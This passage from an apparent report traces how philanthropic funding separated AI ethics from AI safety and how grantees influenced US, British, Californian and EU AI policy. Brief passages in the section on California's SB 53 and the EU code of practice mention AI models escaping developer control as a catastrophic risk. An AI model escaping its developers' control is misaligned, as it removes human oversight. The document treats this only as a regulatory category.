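Taillandier and colleagues also describe a decision that separated the fields more directly. When effective altruists funded work on tropical diseases, they found established experts, though they often disagreed with those experts' priorities. On advanced AI, Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise". A donor who believes that will try to create new experts instead of paying existing ones. Open Philanthropy looked for them mainly in machine learning and in the small institutes already concerned with catastrophe, although it could have looked among people who studied the social effects of computers.

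Those institutes also supplied much of the vocabulary. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the continuing use of terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it) to MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The donors kept the institutes open when few other people used these terms, but did not invent the terms. Later grants gave mainstream researchers a reason to learn them or, as Open Philanthropy suspected, to relabel their existing work.

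The word "safety" could have covered both fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An audit of biased hiring software would qualify. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The funders' concentration on catastrophe probably reinforced that usage, though Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing this way for more than a decade before the large grants.

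### How AI safety recruits

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) gives the most detailed account of recruitment. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton took up the subject because of events in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through his FTX Future Fund. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. To see how it sustains itself, they examined its web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

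They conclude that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Someone could follow this path without meeting an AI ethics researcher.

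Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed also kept meeting people who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community," so friendship evidently accounted for some of what critics attribute to money.

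The study shows how recruitment can keep newcomers inside one community, but not how much the grants contributed. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they have nothing to compare AI safety with. Ethics funders also relied heavily on people they knew. The study began seven years after Musk's gift, which made it hard to separate what donors had built from what already existed.

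### Separate venues and jobs

Both sets of donors funded separate institutions. Safety researchers built much of theirs outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they escaped academia's "baggage" but perhaps lost some of its strengths. On the ethics side, the Initiative helped turn a travelling workshop, held at large machine-learning conferences, into an independent conference. Safety researchers at those larger conferences could easily drop in on the workshop, but they had to make a separate trip to attend the new conference.

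The two camps can also end up publishing in different venues without any help from donors. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society. They told Hendrix that they had started it because researchers were struggling to publish such work in computing venues. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had complained that papers were too negative about a community or generalised too much about it. This is the editors' account, and some of the reviewers may have been right. But if it is accurate, reviewers were pushing critics of AI safety towards journals that few safety researchers read.

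### Did an ideology direct the money?

Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) put the case for the influence of money most bluntly in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022): "Research priorities follow the funding." Effective altruists were paying to recruit students at leading universities, where their groups taught courses on AI safety. The FTX Future Fund was also sponsoring a safety workshop at one of the main machine-learning conferences, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru had never seen prizes of that size in any academic subject. The prizes were clearly meant to attract outsiders, though nobody has shown how many winners changed subject to get one.

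In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked what motivated the funding. They began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argued that engineers can test a system with a specific use but cannot properly test one as undefined as AGI. They therefore asked why so many companies treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

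Their answer is a group of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many of their members expect technology to produce minds far superior to ours, and hope that those minds will spread through space. Torres says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym was convenient because people such as Bostrom had ties to several of these movements.

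In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its racism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Torres thinks we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI without these ideologies.

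Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's main donor and became DeepMind's first investor. The link to eugenics matters for deciding whether the goals are good, but it is little help in working out what a particular grant changed.

The argument also implies that the money mattered less as an original cause. If shared beliefs led Thiel, Tallinn and others to choose both their friends and their grantees, those beliefs had divided the two sides before the large grants, which then widened the division. A donor with other beliefs would have spent the same sum on different research.

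Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label reveals assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom notice they share, much as Republicans and Democrats both take liberal democracy for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also points out that every social movement raises money and recruits. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". People who believe that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than people who don't.

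The interviews by Taillandier and colleagues support the first objection. The researchers found effective altruists arguing over whether AI deserved priority at all, and some tension between the movement's leaders and other members. But the interviews count against the claim about facts. One graduate student had resisted the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which deals with the value of future lives.

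### Did papers follow the grants?

If research follows funding, papers on a subject should multiply after the grants arrive. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong tried to check this for AI safety, using a hand-collected table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. The events include grants, papers and new organisations, each with a source and a confidence rating. The table has 79 grants with a definite recipient, amount and year, worth $763.6 million in total. The writer measured research by counting preprints that use the typical terms of each research direction.

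The number of papers in a research direction rarely tracked the grants it received. Interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants, yet the number of preprints on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. It had about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict, based on the average number of papers per dollar. Governance had fewer papers than its grants would predict. Preprints on training models with human feedback rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same four years with no itemised grants, as companies adopted the method for ordinary products.

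These figures count against the simplest version of Gebru's claim, but the $1 million is almost certainly far too low. Open Philanthropy's annual totals in the data sum to $304.5 million, but its itemised grants total only $176.8 million, so much of its spending is not assigned to a research direction. Another $326 million of the itemised money went to field-building, which includes fellowships where a newcomer could learn interpretability.

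The table also leaves out investment in Anthropic, whose researchers published much of the best-known work on interpretability. Gebru reported in Wired that the company had raised $704 million, most of it from rich effective altruists such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Some people who had donated to safety research were now funding it as shareholders.

The hand-collected dataset has other limits. The writer searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which may be the only reason some years have more entries. The counts also depend heavily on the search terms. Removing "interpretability", a word also common in ordinary machine learning, cut that direction's count severalfold. The Future of Life Institute made 37 awards in 2015 alone, so a list of 79 grants must omit or combine many. Some entries are government budgets rather than payments, and the table lists Open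 Philanthropy's first grant to Stuart Russell's centre as lasting two years instead of five.

Even a perfect table of this kind could miss the effect of the founding grants, because a student who began a doctorate with donor money in 2016 might not publish their main work until 2021 or later, under a heading that did not exist when the grant began. The data also cover only AI safety, so they cannot show whether anyone moved into the field from ethics.

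FTX, a large donor to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. In the LessWrong data, safety preprints more than doubled the next year, from 427 to 890, so the field did not need Bankman-Fried in particular. These figures don't show how it would have done without any donors, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety donor, also more than doubled its grants, from $18.1 million to $42.3 million, and ChatGPT had just drawn wide interest to AI.

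### Other causes

Academic disciplines would have kept many of these people apart anyway. Campos and Schiff find branches of AI ethics in many subjects, including philosophy, policy, sociology, economics, communications and history, while work on extreme risks is unusually technical. A sociologist needs publications that other sociologists respect, and has little reason to write a paper on reward functions. As Bo and colleagues' survey suggested, disciplines divide researchers more over methods than over risks. But disciplinary differences don't explain why computer scientists who work on fairness so seldom write with those who work on alignment, since both groups have the same training and often attend the same conferences.

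Beliefs about the future explain more of that gap. Safety researchers worry far more about catastrophe than other AI experts do, and someone who expects dangerous machines within 20 years has a reason to study them now, even without a grant. These disagreements predate the large grants, though campus groups and careers advice later spread one side's expectations to people who had never thought about the question.

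The two groups also had different members. Surveys cited by Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists as mostly white men aged 25 to 34 and unusually well educated; 46% are vegan. Several of the best-known critics in AI ethics are Black women, and their foundations deliberately supported people from marginalised communities. Researchers often find co-authors among friends, so these differences could separate the fields even where their questions overlapped. Donors who chose grantees through their own networks would then have preserved the difference without intending to.

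Company hiring probably mattered more than grants after 2020. Companies owned the newest models, and safety researchers who wanted to study their inner workings often had to work there. Companies still employed ethics researchers, but Gebru's dispute with Google over her paper on large language models gave critics a strong reason to distrust corporate laboratories just as many safety researchers were joining them. De et al. (2026) argue that well-resourced organisations can use talk of "safety" strategically to influence the public and regulators. If so, companies have been shifting the boundary between ethics and safety for their own reasons.

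The hiring explanation partly overlaps with the donor explanation, though. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and people from the early safety circle invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies would have hired AI researchers anyway, but without that circle they might have hired fewer who worried about losing control of AI.

Public quarrels made relations worse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the paper behind Gebru's dispute with Google. She and her co-authors replied that it ignored harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, and they called for rules on transparency. Both sides wanted governments to restrain the companies. Yet Torres placed the institute in the same community as people who want to build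 AGI as fast as possible, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Some effective altruists were equally dismissive. When somebody reposted Gebru's Wired article on their forum, one reader described such criticism as "bad-faith hit-pieces". Another reader thought she was wrong about the investors' influence but wanted to work on the harms she listed. Exchanges like these may discourage people from working together, but they came too late to explain a separation that was already wide in 2015.

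### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics of AI safety often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. If they are right, the donors who funded AI safety also weakened AI ethics.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities.

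People worried more about immediate harm than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harm. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

This is good evidence that a frightening headline does not make readers forget about discrimination or false news. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, also suggests that the public is not especially moved by the risk of extinction. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group.

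But survey respondents can worry about two things at once, while a legislator with one free afternoon, a newspaper with one front page or a student choosing a doctorate has to give something up. Ahmed's version of the argument is about people who have to choose. She told Hendrix that policymakers who spend time on speculative risks have less time for problems that already have testable solutions. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she adds that donors pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with the safety movement's assumptions about AI. Hoes and Gilardi did not test any of this, so the title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is broader than their experiments can support.

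The argument is weakest for the founding grants. If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety, it would more likely have funded work on pandemics or another global catastrophic risk than work on biased software. The two fields competed much more directly for researchers' time than for this money. A machine-learning student who might have worked on fairness could take a safety fellowship instead, but nobody has counted how many did.

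### What would have differed without the grants

Without these funders, the division would almost certainly still exist. The two sides were already far apart by the end of 2014, and later advances in AI would have given both new recruits. OpenAI and DeepMind had rich backers of their own, so some research on controlling advanced AI would have gone ahead inside companies.

The grants' effect on the width of the division is harder to judge, because they separated the fields in some ways and connected them in others. They gave each field its own institutions and let newcomers build careers without much contact with the other. But the Future of Life Institute's awards and Russell's centre also brought AI safety into university computer science, where fairness researchers were already publishing. Without that money, the safety side might have remained a few small institutes with even less contact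 with anyone in ethics. The two fields would still probably be somewhat closer without the grants, since a smaller safety field could not have offered so many people a complete career. This is a guess about the net effect, and the available data cannot confirm it.

The grants probably had their largest effect on the relative size of the two fields. The LessWrong table lists about $128 million in safety grants from 2014 to 2019, more than five times what the Initiative awarded between 2017 and 2022. Two-thirds of the safety money went to OpenAI, which had other backers, and to the new policy centre at Georgetown. The remaining $43 million or so supported people and institutions that had few other sources of funding. Ethics research would have lost less without its main early fund, because universities, older foundations and companies were already interested in it. Its conference would probably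 have started later, and some of its campaigns would have had fewer lawyers.

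## How did the funded institutions influence policy?

Staff at an institution funded by the safety donors gave the White House draft text for part of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Several safety groups also backed California's 2025 law on the most powerful models. On the ethics side, researchers from the fairness conference helped write an earlier White House statement of principles. The effect of the grants behind these contributions is harder to establish than the contributions themselves, because companies, elections and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also changed what governments were willing to do.

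For a grant to influence a rule, the money has to reach an institution, someone from the institution has to get access to an official or a draft, and the draft has to become a rule. This section calls a step documented if records or people on both sides confirm it, claimed if only an interested party asserts it, and inferred if the only evidence is timing or similar wording.

### The nuclear precedent

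When Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI policy, it had in mind the example of a foundation-funded task force whose work led to a US programme for dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. Luke Muehlhauser opened *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with this example in late 2020. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of such weapons, and Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, and several colleagues wrote its main report. In 1991 Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft a law with the senators' aides. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped to dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

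Every step in that story is documented, and Nunn said the report had "an astounding effect" on him and other senators. But Carter also recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan. The foundations may therefore have improved and sped up a law that two powerful senators wanted anyway.

Muehlhauser had no equivalent law to propose for AI. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. He showed why this mattered with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

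0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

so each unit costs $50,000.

Open Philanthropy spent most of its policy money on research, training and advice, and less on campaigns for particular rules. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly meant to improve AI governance. Many went to national security think tanks, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was the only civil-liberties group on the list. This approach makes influence hard to trace, because training people without telling them what to argue for leaves few records connecting a grant to a rule.

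### From Georgetown to the White House

The largest grant on the list, $55 million, went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. By the time Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

CSET's best-documented route into government was through its staff. Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. According to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than Open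 Philanthropy.

Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Muehlhauser later wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that chip export controls were among the most concrete progress anyone had made on the worst AI risks. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view.

The grant, the appointments and the policy are documented, but the causal link from the grant to the policy is inferred. Matheny was a senior intelligence official before CSET existed, and the US government had military reasons to keep advanced chips from China. The Examiner itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them.

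Critics also saw a conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. The company later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

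### Fellows in Congress

The argument over donors became public in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). In it, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

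A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily for the government. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators leading the Senate majority's plans for AI legislation, though at least one dealt mainly with biosecurity. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition and that talk of extinction would divert Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might give AI only "one shot" before turning to something else.

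Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not assign them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Bordelon had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview.

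The money and the placements are documented, but there is no documented evidence of their effect on legislation. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, which Congress never passed. The AI companies also had no single position that the fellows could have served. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

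Horizon probably influenced careers more than particular bills. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge was recommending the institute to donors.

Other donors had also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) drew attention to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had indirectly paid people at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That office wrote the Biden administration's main statement on AI ethics.

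### What governments adopted

Most of the main texts contain something from both agendas, but in very different proportions:

| Text | Closer to AI ethics | Closer to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (US, 2022) | Protection from discrimination, privacy, explanations, access to a human | Testing before use |
| Biden's executive order (US, 2023) | Civil rights, privacy, effects on workers | Reports on the training and testing of very powerful models |
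| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Fairness, bias, privacy | Possible catastrophic harm from the most advanced models |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | Assessments of effects on fundamental rights, bans on some uses | Testing and risk reduction for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | A plan for public computing power that is "equitable" | Plans for catastrophic risk, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
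| Trump's executive order (US, 2026) | Nothing substantial | Voluntary government access to some models before release |

### The Blueprint and the 2023 order

The White House published the Blueprint, a set of principles with no legal force, in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler helped write it. Friedler had been a programme chair of the 2018 fairness conference, which the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had helped to fund. Rashida Richardson, a former policy research director at AI Now, also worked in the White House science office.

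The documented link between the ethics side's institutions and the Blueprint is therefore the people involved in both. The effect of the Initiative's money is much less clear, because Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had published together on discrimination by software in 2015, before the Initiative existed.

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 cited the Blueprint as a step for federal agencies to build on. The order's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*), lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption among its subjects. Section 4, which was closer to AI safety, required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests.

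RAND's part in section 4 is the best evidence that a safety grantee influenced the text of a policy. Matheny had become RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $15.5 million for work on advanced AI and biosecurity, to be spent at his discretion.

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and were especially involved in section 4. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to Congress in September 2023. Cruz had reason to overstate RAND's role, since he opposed the order and accused RAND of helping the government censor Americans. But Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, and a RAND spokesperson later described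 the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

So RAND contributed to the text, though the two sides disagree about how much. Any claim that Open Philanthropy's money made the difference is again an inference. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, and by April 2023 he already had a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which was too soon for that month's grant to have produced it. He sent the plan to several people at the Omidyar Network, one of the main donors to the ethics Initiative. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, but Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND employees were worried.

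The order did not create the licences that Alstott and Matheny wanted, which would probably have needed an act of Congress. Its reporting rules also followed promises seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. By then, ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for politicians who had never heard of RAND's work on it.

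### Revocation and a partial return

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, ending its sections on both discrimination and powerful models. A sympathetic administration had been able to give little lasting protection to either agenda.

Part of the safety agenda returned in June 2026 with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and has no provisions on discrimination or jobs.

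Events and companies explain this order better than any grant does. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* connects it with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced about two months earlier and had exposed weaknesses in important software. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited technology executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Kahn (2026) attributes the delay to pressure from technology billionaires in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

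Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". This order resembles Biden's, but that does not show that RAND or CSET influenced it. The safety donors may have influenced it indirectly through their early investments in Anthropic.

Donors on the other side also spend heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national AI policy, has taken money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to reports collected in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. An allied group launched a $10 million campaign for such a policy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says that policy groups need a wider range of donors and that some conservative groups doing useful work might not suit its own main funder.

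A national policy could override state laws that both agendas rely on. One safety group criticised a House proposal for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

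### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53 belongs mostly to the safety agenda. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for a better approach. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. All developers of these models must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

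The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet this definition.

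The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more than 50 supporters of the bill, including the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, both early recipients of safety grants. Support extended beyond the safety field to trade unions, privacy groups and children's advocates. AI Now, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League, which the ethics donors had funded, are not listed as supporters or opponents.

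Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's three sponsors, credits the law to a campaign of several years by Wiener and the sponsoring groups (*Victory! Governor Signs SB 53*, 2025). But the bill's text followed the advice of Newsom's experts and companies' existing practices. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Muehlhauser counts companies' safety policies among the achievements of people worried about AI risk, so the safety field may have influenced the law partly through company staff.

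Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying also weakened the bill. Late amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from whistleblower protections. Business groups still objected that the law focused on large companies when small ones could also build dangerous models.

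New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has also returned to auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the state has set standards for independent AI audits, which the governor's office calls the first in the country.

People advising California on SB 53 move between the state, donors and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) offers the state detailed guidance on how to apply the law. Since working on it, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, two have joined Coefficient Giving, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves give donors and companies a way to learn what regulators are thinking, but they do not show that anyone changed the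 advice to please a future employer.

California's legislature has taken up the ethics agenda in separate bills. In 2026 it passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would forbid employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state had such a ban. Employers that rely mainly on software would need a person to corroborate the result and would have to describe the data behind the decision if asked.

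### Bletchley and the British institute

Britain turned towards AI safety quickly. In March 2023 its government published a plan to regulate AI lightly, without new laws. That May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their discussion included "existential threats". A few days later the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence warning about extinction that all three executives had signed.

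Sunak had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned of "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, became its chair. Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined its advisory board, and the Center for AI Safety became one of its partners.

Bordelon wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The claim is broad, but some of the links behind it are documented. They show who advised the government after it had become interested. The companies' meeting with Sunak and the public excitement about ChatGPT better explain why it became interested.

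In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness as problems, but the summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. Before it began, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the event was leaving out the people AI affected most. US Vice President Kamala Harris also tried to widen the discussion. When asked about existential threats, she named false information as one of the greatest dangers to democracy.

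The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or free speech. The new name suited ministers who wanted to attract AI companies, and it moved the institute further from the ethics agenda. But the institute survived a change of government, unlike Biden's order.

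### The European AI Act

The European Union is the only one of the three to have put large parts of both agendas into binding law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a set of rules for particular uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Both sides had access early on, since the Commission had already consulted an expert group that included Jaan Tallinn and a representative of Access Now, a grantee of the ethics Initiative.

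Digital rights campaigners applied much of the pressure to strengthen the rules on particular uses of AI. In November 2021 Access Now and more than 100 other organisations asked legislators to require users of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. The final Act requires this of public bodies and some private firms, including banks that use AI to judge whether people can repay a loan. The request and the result are documented, but the causal link between them is partly inferred, because members of the European Parliament had their own reasons to want the assessments.

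The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute urged legislators to cover them. In April 2023, AI Now, Timnit Gebru and other researchers publicly demanded the same thing, mainly to stop large companies from passing responsibility on to their customers. This was one of the few times the two sides campaigned for the same provision, though for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended.

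ChatGPT made the omission hard to defend. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy still tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The compromise put the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety, so even this part of the Act covers concerns from both the ethics and safety agendas.

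A code of practice published in July 2025, which explains how companies can comply, is closer to the safety agenda. It tells them to examine every such model for four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Muehlhauser had cited the draft code as another example of concrete progress. The experts who led the drafting included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received money from both Open Philanthropy and the ethics Initiative. His role is a documented link between a grantee and the code, but he was one of more than a dozen chairs and vice-chairs, and companies and campaign groups commented on every draft.

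The Act has taken effect in stages, starting with bans on practices such as social scoring in February 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights was due to begin on the same day. But in November 2025, after companies complained that the necessary technical standards were not ready, the Commission proposed delaying that duty and other rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

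## How lasting are the effects of early funding?

The founding grants seem to have had a more lasting effect on people, vocabulary and recruitment than on the institutions that first received the money. Bostrom's institute at Oxford has closed and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative has ended, but most donors who have arrived since 2025 still describe the problem in terms close to one of the two agendas. Some of these donors may soon have hundreds of times as much to give as the founding donors spent, so the early grants may have much less influence over the next decade than they had over the last.

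### Why timing can matter more than size

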